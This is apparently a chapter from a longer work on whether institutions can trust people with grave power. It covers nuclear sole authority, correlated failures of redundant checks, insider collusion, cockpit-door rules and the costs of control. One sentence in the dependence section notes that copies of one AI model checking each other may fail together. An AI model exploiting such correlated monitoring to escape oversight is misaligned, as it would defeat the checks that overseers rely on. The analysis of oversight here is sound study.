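Two former naval officers disagree over whether officers should question orders to use nuclear weapons. John Gower wrote that the military has no formal role in advising on or deciding nuclear use. Robert Forsyth, who commanded submarines in the 1970s and now opposes Britain's nuclear force, replied that those who obey without question could be guilty of a war crime (*Hand on the button sub chiefs 'not legally responsible' for nuclear attack*, Democrat Online, 2020). In the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom*, Gower writes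 that the power to release the weapons has always belonged to the prime minister, nominated ministers or, in an extreme emergency before the present submarine force existed, a senior air force commander.

### The president needs nobody's agreement

American safeguards restrict everyone below the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* traces this sole authority to 1945. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the order for General Carl Spaatz to bomb Hiroshima and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Truman had little part in preparing the order, although he later insisted that the final decision had been his.

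Truman took control of the atomic bomb in August 1945, after the first two had been dropped, and halted further atomic attacks. A 1948 policy let the president decide to use nuclear weapons whenever he judged it necessary. Sole authority therefore began as a check on the armed forces, which might otherwise have used the bomb like any other weapon, but it provided no equivalent check on the president. Kennedy remarked in 1962 that there was no logical reason for a president to have this power, and that history had given it to him.

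A president who wants to launch will probably consult military and civilian advisers, but does not have to follow their advice. To prove who is speaking, the president reads a code from a card to officers at a command centre. The officers check the code and send the missile crews a coded message. The crews compare the message with sealed codes in their safes, then turn their keys together.

Each of the many people involved in these steps checks whether the order is genuine, but none is responsible for deciding whether it is wise. The first check establishes only that the speaker has the card. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff treating him threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI later found the card in a hospital bin.

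The president isn't subject to the Personnel Reliability Program, under which an officer who guards a warhead can lose the job for heavy drinking. Nobody could have decertified Richard Nixon, who was drinking heavily and behaving erratically before he resigned in 1974. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later said he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded officers at the command centre that the procedures required his involvement. He later told Congress that he was following the normal process. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal authority to veto a valid order from the president.

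The president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is the strongest case for premise 3 of the argument from trusted humans, that we rightly trust people with grave responsibilities without proof that they will never betray us. But Americans may not be right to trust presidents this way. In a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of respondents were uncomfortable with sole authority. Its defenders also rarely argue that presidents are especially trustworthy, and mostly argue that the alternatives are too slow or would weaken civilian control.

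### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to command a missile crew in California, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, said he was willing to launch if the order was lawful. He wanted to know what safeguard applied to the president, since so many applied to missile crews.

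The Air Force took Hering out of missile training. It held that an officer in his position did not need to know the answer to his question, and a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He contested the decision and lost, and became a truck driver after leaving the service.

The Air Force had a practical reason to worry about Hering, though its treatment of him looks harsh. A missile officer who intends to judge each order for himself might refuse a valid one, and an enemy might attack if it thought enough officers would refuse. The Air Force wanted crews who would fire whenever they received a genuine order and at no other time. It could build that into a procedure only if someone other than the crews judged whether to fire, and Hering had noticed that this judgement rested with one person.

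Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. General Robert Kehler, who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have declined to proceed if he had doubts about an order's legality. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know. A president could try to replace an officer who refused. A crew underground also has almost no information to judge whether an attack is lawful.

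The case for speed assumes that an attack is already under way. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and detecting and assessing the attack would take much of that time. The president might have ten minutes or less to launch US land-based missiles before they were destroyed. If the defence secretary also had to agree, one unreachable official could block the response, just as one lost key blocked the cryptologists' election.

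The president does not have to fire within minutes to be able to retaliate, because American submarines at sea can survive an attack on the silos. The argument for speed also doesn't apply when the president is considering a first strike and no missiles are on their way. In that case, an hour's delay might do little harm and might prevent a catastrophic mistake.

Most reform proposals therefore concern first use. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed in 2017 that, except in response to an attack, the defence secretary confirm that a launch order is genuine and the attorney general confirm that it is legal.

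The two plans would add different kinds of check. Members of Congress do not owe their jobs to the president, but hundreds of people could not easily debate a secret operation. Cabinet members could decide much faster, but the president appoints and can dismiss them. The president might replace a defence secretary who refused with a more compliant deputy within minutes. Giving the veto to a general would avoid some of that dependence, but it would also return to the armed forces part of the power that Truman took from them.

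Opponents also argue that Congress cannot restrict the president's constitutional power as commander-in-chief. Supporters answer that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which plainly covers starting a nuclear war. No court has settled the question.

The Defense Department told Congress in November 2024 that the president "remains the sole authority" to direct nuclear use. Knight-Boyle described the same policy in 2025, and it appears unchanged in 2026. To change it by law, Congress would need the signature of the president whose power it was limiting, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

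## Collusion, coercion and checks that fail together

Everyone below the president who handles an American nuclear weapon works under several checks, and companies also use several financial controls. Several checks protect an institution far better than one as long as they fail on different occasions, but the extra ones add little if a single mistake, threat or conspiracy can defeat them all.

Suppose five people inspect the same shipment in turn, and each misses a fault one time in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives $0.1^5$, or a one in 100,000 chance that all five miss it. Like the *k*-of-*n* formula, this calculation is right only if one person's failure doesn't make the next person's more likely. Colleagues who share a building, a boss and paperwork rarely meet that condition.

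### How dependence weakens five checks

Dependence between checks is the degree to which the failure of one makes the failure of another more likely. Engineers who study accidents at nuclear power plants often estimate it with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. Let $p$ be the chance that a check fails when nothing has gone wrong before it. If the previous check has just failed, THERP raises that chance to

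$$d + (1-d)p,$$

where $d$ is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. At the level the handbook calls "high dependence", $d$ is one half and the expression becomes $(1+p)/2$. It is as though the second inspector copied the first half the time and made a fresh inspection the other half. With $p = 0.1$, each later inspector misses the fault 55% of the time once the previous one has missed it, so all five miss it with probability

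$$0.1 \times 0.55^4 \approx 0.00915,$$

or about once in 109.

| Dependence | Value of *d* | Chance that the next check fails after a failure | All five checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | about 1 in 22,600 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | about 1 in 3,660 |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | about 1 in 109 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 10 |

Under high dependence, the four extra inspectors make a miss about 11 times rarer, whereas independent ones would make it 10,000 times rarer. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in 100,000 would take 17 inspectors. With complete dependence, the extra inspections don't make a miss any rarer. Copies of a single AI model checking each other might approach this level of dependence.

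The five values of $d$ are little more than educated guesses. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and itself recommended revising them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of students who ran a simulated nuclear plant. In one pair of tasks, five of 15 students failed the first and one of those five also failed the second, which implies a dependence of about 20%. Across the eight pairs they list, the estimates range from 20% to 100%.

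Those estimates are rough, since each depends on one or two students who failed both tasks. They may also be too high for tasks in general, because every listed pair had at least one such student, and a pair without one would get an estimate of zero. The results still make it hard to defend a single value of $d$ for every job. With a newer model from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts examine how the first failure changes the circumstances in which people attempt the next task.

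THERP deals with honest error, and collusion can be worse. Someone who needs a colleague's signature to commit a fraud will often wait until the colleague has agreed, so the second check has failed before the attempt begins. In the earlier example of a 2-of-2 rule, each holder defected with probability 0.001, and both did so once in a million occasions. Suppose instead that a dishonest holder can persuade the other to help one time in twenty. At least one of the two is dishonest on about 2,000 occasions in a million, so they misuse their access on about 100, which is a hundred times the original estimate.

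### Six warheads that nobody checked for

In August 2007, US Air Force crews at Minot, North Dakota, unknowingly loaded six nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Barksdale, Louisiana. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how this happened. The bomber was meant to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six under each wing. Maintenance staff decided to send a different set of six because some of its parts were closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used in their daily work, so a crew collected one of the original sets, which still had its warheads.

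The crew that opened the storage building did not properly check what was on the missiles. The procedure then required the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew to check, and none of them did. If each of these four groups failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. Under THERP's high-dependence assumption, they would all fail about once in 60.

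Even the second figure may be too optimistic for Minot, where shortcuts had become routine. The first inspection should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work going on, but convoy crews had got used to hitching up the trailer during it. Minot had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but had switched to a single sheet of paper. Some crews thought they could follow an instruction to "verify" the payload without looking at it. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson report in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2012) that a safety check had also disappeared from the loading crew's list in the previous ten years. Inspectors had not caught these changes.

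The Defense Science Board acknowledges that the crews may have skipped the checks because they believed no nuclear weapons were involved. They all got that belief from the same faulty paperwork, and each handover probably strengthened it. A driver who receives a trailer from the storage crew can easily assume they have looked inside.

A convoy crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads, but by then the bomber had stood unguarded for nine hours. The crew belonged to a different base from the one that loaded the bomber, which may have made it less likely to assume that others had checked.

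Nobody at Minot was trying to steal a weapon, but a thief who knew about habits like these could have exploited them. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear institute that put two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, in the corridor leading to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, staff switched off the American detector because a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set it off. That left only the less sensitive Russian detector, and every insider knew that a theft was less likely to be detected that day.

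Checks can also fail together because one wears down the people who operate another. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, and hammered on the wall of a uranium store. They set off several alarms, but the guards had apparently grown tired of going out to look. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that would have let guards see the cause had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering before dawn and took it for construction work.

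### Why Sagan warned against adding guards

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure, and described three ways this might happen.

Hiring more guards raises the chance that one of them is an attacker. Such a guard could cause what engineers call a common-mode error, a fault that disables every component at once. An aircraft with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than one with two, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. Similarly, if one guard in a thousand would help terrorists, the chance of having at least one such guard is about 1% in a force of ten and about 5% in a force of fifty. The worry is reasonable, since guards committed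 41% of the insider thefts in a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites that Bunn and Sagan cite.

Guards may also shirk, each paying less attention because colleagues are there to notice trouble. Psychologists have documented this among bystanders at emergencies, who are less likely to help when others are present. Managers may overcompensate by taking on more dangerous work because they feel better protected.

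Matthew Bunn, who later wrote the guide to insider threats with Sagan, gave the best reply. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards are not like spare engines, because they affect one another's work. He even adds to the list of dangers, noting that a site in a hurry to recruit may skimp on background checks. But he shows that the alarming result for shirking depends on an arbitrary assumption. In Sagan's illustration, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a sixth guard reduces the whole force to zero. Bunn instead lets each addition reduce everyone's effectiveness by 15%, or by 5%, of its current level. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the three assumptions give these chances of stopping it:

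| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

No public data show which column is closest to the truth. Bunn thinks the first is the least plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces, and people experienced in running them evidently don't believe that the sixth guard makes the rest useless.

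A larger force can also cope better with a traitor. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the site is in serious trouble, whereas a force of twenty could probably still win. A small force may have too few people to apply a two-person rule. Guards who expect to be outnumbered may also run away, as some at American power plants told interviewers they would.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. With infiltration alone, security could fall as a site hired more guards, because managers' capacity to supervise them stayed fixed. Shirking alone wasted money, but it made the damage worse when infiltration was also present. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security. When supervision grew along with the guard force, security reached the intended level. The simulation applies Sagan's ideas to assumed numbers, so it can't show how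 often infiltration or shirking happens at real sites. It does suggest that the main danger is hiring guards faster than managers can expand supervision.

Bunn recommended using mock attacks, designed by people independent of the guards, to measure the effect of guard numbers. A scandal at Y-12 that became public the same year shows why that independence matters. For years, the security contractor had told its officers in advance, sometimes three weeks ahead, which buildings the mock attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. The guards received "outstanding" ratings, and the contractor collected bonuses.

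### Recruited and coerced partners

One dishonest insider may be enough if robbers can force the honest ones to help. On 26 November 1983 Anthony Black, a security guard, let an armed gang into a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. The robbers poured petrol over staff and threatened to set them alight unless they helped to open the vault. They left with about three tonnes of gold worth some £26 million. A rule that assumed at most one dishonest employee would have failed even though the assumption was true, because fear made Black's colleagues cooperate.

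Robbers took a similar sum from the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, men dressed as police officers went to two managers' homes, kidnapped their families and forced the managers to carry out the theft. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers, Chris Ward, with taking part willingly and called his family's kidnapping a sham. He denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008.

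Better vetting would not have prevented this, since even a loyal manager may open a vault to save a spouse or child. Requiring a third local manager would only have meant that the robbers had to take another family hostage. A time lock, or a code that only someone in another city can release, is harder to defeat by taking hostages, because the people under threat do not control it. American coded locks protect warheads from their crews in the same way. Bunn and Sagan cite a review of major crimes that found this kind of coercion often succeeds.

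Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards willingly worked together to kill her. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister sent troops into the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, to remove armed separatists. After death threats, officials put extra guards at her residence, but the officer in charge of her security later said they had been trying to prevent an attack from outside. Other officials suggested keeping Sikh guards on the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. On 31 October two Sikh guards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, shot her dead.

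Beant Singh was a long-serving bodyguard and a personal favourite, while Satwant Singh was a recent addition. Because their records differed, they might have seemed to be independent checks on each other, but the same event had given both a motive. The case fits Sagan's warning that adding guards can bring in an attacker, although Beant Singh might have killed Indira Gandhi without help. The case gives no reason to think Sikh guards in general were disloyal. A screen that removed them all would have excluded many loyal people, as the polygraph does in the National Research Council's example.

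### How often insiders collude

Many nuclear sites plan for only one dishonest insider. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders, and only a few thought a conspiracy even "somewhat credible". Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in the database of guarded non-nuclear sites.

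The experts might be right that conspiracies are rare at nuclear plants, where insider crimes of any kind are rare. The database covers other industries and only crimes that came to light. But if there is anything like one conspiracy for every nine insiders who act alone, it's hard to see why a single insider should be highly credible and a conspiracy barely credible. Conspiracies would be much rarer than that if insiders defected independently. If each of two colleagues were disloyal with probability 0.001, both would be disloyal only about once for every 2,000 times that exactly one was. But real conspirators can look for a partner among the whole staff, and can persuade someone who would never have acted alone.

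Insiders have colluded in at least one nuclear case. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it had stopped them.

Figures for fraud are much higher. In ACFE's 2026 survey, 49% of cases involved more than one perpetrator.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
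|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

Some of the partners were outsiders. When ACFE asked who else had taken part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. Dividing work between colleagues may not stop a fraud that involves a vendor. The water company's pump maker would complain about a missing payment unless it was sharing the proceeds. Median losses were higher when the partners were vendors ($240,000) or customers ($372,000) than when they were other employees ($200,000).

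The survey probably exaggerates how common collusion is. ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest fraud they had investigated during the period. Frauds by several people tend to be larger, so those by individuals were more likely to be left out. The overall share also depends on where the cases come from, as collusion appeared in only 33% of those from the United States and Canada.

Undetected frauds could bias the figures in either direction. Two people can hide a theft that neither could hide alone, so investigators may miss more conspiracies than solo frauds. But conspirators can quarrel or confess, as one of the Victorian gold robbers did.

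The survey also does not prove that a second or third partner causes the higher loss. A scheme to falsify a company's accounts may need several people because it is large, and a group may form only when there is enough money to share. The ranges also overlap. A quarter of frauds by individuals cost at least $250,000, while a quarter of those by three or more people cost $65,000 or less. Still, we would expect larger losses if partners can get past controls that would stop one person.

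### Making checks more independent

Two checkers who answer to the same manager can both fail when that manager tells them to. Companies can reduce this danger by giving them different reporting lines. For example, internal auditors can report to a committee of outside directors instead of the finance chief whose accounts they examine. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $100,000 at organisations with an independent audit committee and $125,000 at those without one. This difference is among the smaller ones in the survey, and the comparison has the same weaknesses as the other comparisons of controls.

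Checkers also need their own evidence. The Defense Science Board recommended that crews return to comparing serial numbers and signing a formal document whenever a nuclear-capable missile changes hands, as crews moving warheads for long-range missiles still did. A signature makes each crew answerable for what it saw, so it can't rely on the previous crew, though a careless person can still sign without looking. The board also wanted missiles with nuclear warheads kept in separate buildings from those without, which would prevent some mix-ups without relying on a check.

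Rotation breaks up pairs who have come to trust each other too much or have agreed to steal together. Suppose a site has twenty qualified people and picks two at random for each daily shift. There are 190 possible pairs, so two conspirators have a one in 190 chance of working together on a given day. But over a year they have about an 85% chance of sharing at least one shift. Rotation therefore does little to stop patient conspirators unless the site also keeps them from learning long in advance when they will work together.

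Outside auditors are less likely to owe their jobs to the people they check, but they can still depend on those people for information. An auditor who accepts a bank statement from the trader under examination provides little independent check. If the auditor gets the statement directly from the bank, the trader has to recruit an accomplice there or forge a message from the bank. ACFE found a median loss of $100,000 with an outside audit of the accounts and $150,000 without one.

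Channels for informants exploit conspirators' difficulty in trusting one another. If each person who knows about a fraud has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, a fraud known to two people has an 81% chance of staying secret, and one known to five has a 59% chance. Conspirators choose their partners carefully, so the real chance that one of them reports it may be smaller. But colleagues, customers and suppliers who aren't part of the fraud may also notice it.

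Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied about a third. Organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000 and took 12 months to detect the fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at those without one.

ACFE also states that employees were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip if their organisation gave them fraud training. It bases this on the fact that 71% of the employees who gave tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of organisations in the survey trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained staff even if training made no difference. Allowing for that, a trained workforce was only about 1.2 times as likely as an untrained one to produce a tip.

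Employees need a way to report suspicions about a manager to someone that manager does not control. A small firm may employ no such person, which makes an outside channel more valuable. Only 24% of the victim organizations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones.

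## What it costs to treat staff as possible adversaries

Critics of controls worry most about damage to loyalty. Employees supplied more than half the tips that exposed frauds in ACFE's survey, so a company that makes honest staff feel like suspects may lose some of its best information about fraud. Controls also take money and time, and some create new dangers.

### Money and delay

A post that someone must fill day and night needs 8,760 hours of work a year. If each employee works 1,700 hours, the post takes just over five people. Requiring two people to be present at all times takes about five more, all of whom need vetting and training. If each costs the employer £60,000 a year, the second person adds about £310,000 a year for that post, whether or not anyone ever tries to misuse it.

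False alarms also make screening expensive. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, 1,598 loyal employees fail the test, along with eight spies. If an investigator needs ten working days to clear each loyal employee, the agency needs more than seventy investigators for a year.

Busy people look for ways around safeguards that slow them down, which can weaken those safeguards. Convoy crews at Minot saved time by hitching up the trailer during a 45-minute inspection, and then failed to notice six nuclear warheads.

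### A door that kept the captain out

After the September 2001 attacks, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf used one of these doors to lock the captain out, then deliberately crashed the plane, killing everyone on board.

*Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight. The captain left the cockpit during the cruise. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He had briefly selected 100 feet several times while alone on the previous flight, possibly as a rehearsal. He ignored the door buzzer, calls from the cabin and air traffic controllers, and what sounded like violent blows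 on the door. About ten minutes after he began the descent, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

The cockpit door had an emergency code in case the pilots passed out, but a pilot inside could block it. The BEA found that the people who wrote the rules had assumed a deliberate threat would come from the cabin and had not fully considered one from the cockpit.

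This problem is hard to fix by changing the lock. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent in flight and left the cockpit. He later tried to get back in with his code, but passengers restrained him while the first officer and an off-duty captain landed the aircraft. A door that always opened to a crew member's code would have let him in, though it would also have let the Germanwings captain back into his cockpit. The BEA considered fingerprint locks, keys and moving the toilet inside the secure area, but recommended none of them. It judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat, and each change would have weakened security or cost money with little gain.

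### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, advised airlines to keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or to find an equivalent safeguard. This usually meant that a flight attendant came in when a pilot went out.

The BEA thought the attendant could open the door in an emergency, and that company might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking. But it did not expect the rule to prevent every deliberate crash. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed an airliner with his co-pilot in the cockpit, killing 44 people. The rule also gave more people access to the cockpit, any of whom might be dangerous.

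EASA surveyed the industry about the rule in early 2016 and published the answers in its *Summary of survey results* (2016). Individual pilots sent 86% of the nearly 3,800 replies. To limit their weight in the results, the agency counted all the airlines, national authorities and trade associations that replied but only a sample of individuals. Of the 268 respondents counted, 165 said the measure was not effective and appropriate, 81 said it was, and 22 had no opinion. Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned harm to security. They also mentioned distracted pilots and extra work and stress for cabin crew, and some complained that airlines had not said what the attendant should do.

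That July EASA told airlines to assess the risks themselves and decide whether to keep the rule. Its evidence was weak. The survey collected opinions, many of them from people who had to follow the rule, and the agency warned that the respondents might not represent the industry. In 2015 its task force had found no reported incident caused by a flight attendant's presence in the cockpit, although airlines in many countries had used the procedure for years.

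On 18 May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) went back to recommending two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. It cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the practice is mandatory, and at European airlines that had kept it. The agency now judges that the rule's side effects do not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. The advice is still not binding, and a national authority may accept an alternative if the airline documents that it is equally safe.

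The new version also deals with some of the complaints from 2016. The attendant should have training, more than a year's experience with the airline, and a defined job that includes working the door and keeping clear of the controls. Airlines should not send the most senior attendant, whom passengers would need in an emergency.

EASA gives illness as its main reason for the change. A lone pilot who faints can endanger an aircraft, as a suicidal one can, but fainting is much easier to discuss with staff because a rule that guards against it does not imply that any pilot is a murderer.

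Four months later, an attack showed how little a second person in the cockpit may be able to do. On 30 September 2026 the co-pilot of a flydubai aircraft from Dubai to Tel Aviv allegedly attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe while both men were at their posts. *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026) reports that the aircraft fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. The captain said he opened the door in a "last push" to get help, according to *Indian flydubai pilot opened cockpit door to save passengers* (Al-Monitor, 2026). *flydubai incident* (Pavithran, 2026) gives the account of prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates, who said a pilot travelling to fly the return leg saw the door opening and closing oddly, got in with the access code, and overpowered the co-pilot with help from a crew member and passengers. The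 investigation continues, but on this account the captain survived because people outside could get in.

After a flydubai co-pilot used the cockpit's crash axe to try to seize control of a flight, airline executives conceded that it was hard to guard against a rogue pilot. Eyal Hulata, Israel's former national security adviser, predicted heavier screening of crews (Metz, Yamat and Marcelo, *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under fresh scrutiny*, 2026). There seems to have been room for more screening. Officials told the Associated Press that Oman had barred the co-pilot from flying because of suspected extremist views before flydubai hired him (*FlyDubai co-pilot used cockpit’s crash axe to try seizing control of flight*, 2026). A diplomat said that his pre-employment checks had apparently concentrated on criminal convictions.

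### When admitting a problem can end a career

More screening can also lead people to hide problems. The Germanwings co-pilot had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would lapse if the depression returned. Between his annual examinations, the system relied on him to report any relapse. From December 2014 he saw several doctors, one of whom diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended hospital treatment. He did not tell an aviation doctor, and he did not give the airline all his sick notes.

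The BEA thought he probably feared losing the right to fly. His insurance would have paid him roughly what his training had cost, but nothing for lost income. He may also have been too ill to judge his own condition, in which case a more lenient rule might not have persuaded him to report it. His doctors could have warned the authorities, but German law gave them little guidance on when public safety outweighed a patient's privacy.

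Much stricter testing might not have caught him either. Aviation medicine generally tolerates about a 1% annual chance that a pilot will be suddenly incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. The BEA noted that a second pilot is much less protection against someone who wants to crash, and suggested a target of 0.01% for that kind of mental disorder. It doubted that examinations could achieve this, since symptoms come and go and patients can conceal them. Most specialists it consulted opposed extensive psychiatric evaluation of every pilot, which could ground healthy pilots for long periods.

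It therefore recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a known history of mental illness, along with measures to reduce what pilots stand to lose by being honest. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already let some pilots fly on approved antidepressants under medical supervision. In the French nuclear industry, a worker found unfit can move to another job on the same salary. These arrangements are less strict so that employees will disclose information only they have. In the Personnel Reliability Program, too, an officer who expects to be decertified for drinking has a reason not to mention it.

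### An experiment on control and goodwill

People can withhold cooperation because they fear losing their jobs, but some may also do less for an employer simply because it has shown that it doesn't trust them. If this effect were large, an institution might sometimes be safer trusting its staff outright, which would strengthen premise 3 of the argument from trusted humans.

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students anonymously and gave one of each pair, the agent, 120 points. The agent could give any number of these to the other student, the principal, who had none, and the experimenters doubled whatever the agent gave. A purely selfish agent would give nothing.

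Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice open or impose a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment. Agents stated in advance what they would give in each case, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare each agent's decisions with and without a minimum.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift without control | Average gift with control | Principals who imposed it |
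|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

Imposing a minimum forced selfish agents to give something, but many others gave less than they would have given freely. With a minimum of 5, the second effect was much larger, and the average gift fell by half. With a minimum of 20, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Most principals chose not to impose a minimum, apparently because they expected agents to respond badly to control. When the available minimum was low, principals who didn't impose it earned more on average than those who did.

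In another treatment, the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum of 10. Agents then gave 28.7 on average, compared with 17.5 when the principal had chosen the same minimum. They seem to have objected to the principal's decision to impose the limit, not to the limit itself.

Later experiments found a smaller effect. In a 2012 paper, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions of the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, using 476 students in all. Some agents again gave less when the principal set a minimum, but the results largely conflicted with the original ones. The loss of goodwill was usually too small to cancel the principal's gain from the minimum.

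In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic tested when people accept control. Its hidden costs were lower when the principal did not aim it at one particular agent, and when it protected something the principal already owned. Both conditions are common in banks and weapons stores, where a rule usually covers everyone in a post and guards the institution's own property.

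Giving to a stranger is also very different from not stealing from an employer. Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder studied something closer to employee theft in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016), a field experiment in which they hired students to identify euro coins. Checking the work for mistakes improved it only when the penalties were harsh, and it made the students less punctual whatever the penalty, apparently because they resented it. About 10% of the students stole coins, and monitoring their accuracy made no difference to that.

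Monitoring aimed at theft itself can work well. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. They report in *Cleaning House* (2015) that theft fell and revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because existing staff behaved differently. Any resentment among the waiters was not enough to stop revenue from rising. The restaurants weren't chosen at random, but they adopted the software at different times, so a general upturn in trade is a less likely explanation for the rise.

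### Frey and Pettit against rules for knaves

The economist Bruno Frey attacked Hume's maxim in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). Many citizens pay their taxes and obey the law partly because they think they should. Frey argues that when rules presume bad faith, these people conclude that their good faith goes unrecognised, so they act on it less and do only what the rules can enforce. A government that responds with harsher rules may then produce more of the behaviour it feared. Rules that people see as supporting them can strengthen their good faith.

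Part of Frey's evidence comes from Switzerland, where cantons that gave citizens more direct say over public decisions had less tax evasion. That fits the theory, but cantons differ in many other ways, and people who trust their neighbours may both vote for more participation and cheat less. Swiss tax offices also check returns and fine evaders. Frey accepts that a constitution needs some protection against knaves, but he objects to making distrust its general principle.

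In earlier work on employment, Frey expected monitoring to do the most damage where a boss and a worker know each other personally. A shop owner who starts searching the bag of an assistant of ten years changes their relationship, whereas a traveller screened at an airport has no such relationship to lose. If Frey is right, a small charity has more reason than a missile base to worry about crowding out.

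In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit proposes a complier-centred strategy, which starts with people already disposed to do the right thing, as an alternative to a deviant-centred one, which starts with the people most likely to misbehave and applies strong penalties to everyone. On his view, most officials do not constantly calculate their own advantage. Threatening them with penalties may lead them to start, and it deprives them of credit for acting well.

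Pettit would first use screens, which affect who gets a post and which options its holder has. Any sanctions should then support people who are inclined to comply, for example by letting them earn a good reputation. Severe penalties should exist for real knaves, but only as a last resort when milder measures have failed. This escalation owes much to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's work on how regulators deal with companies.

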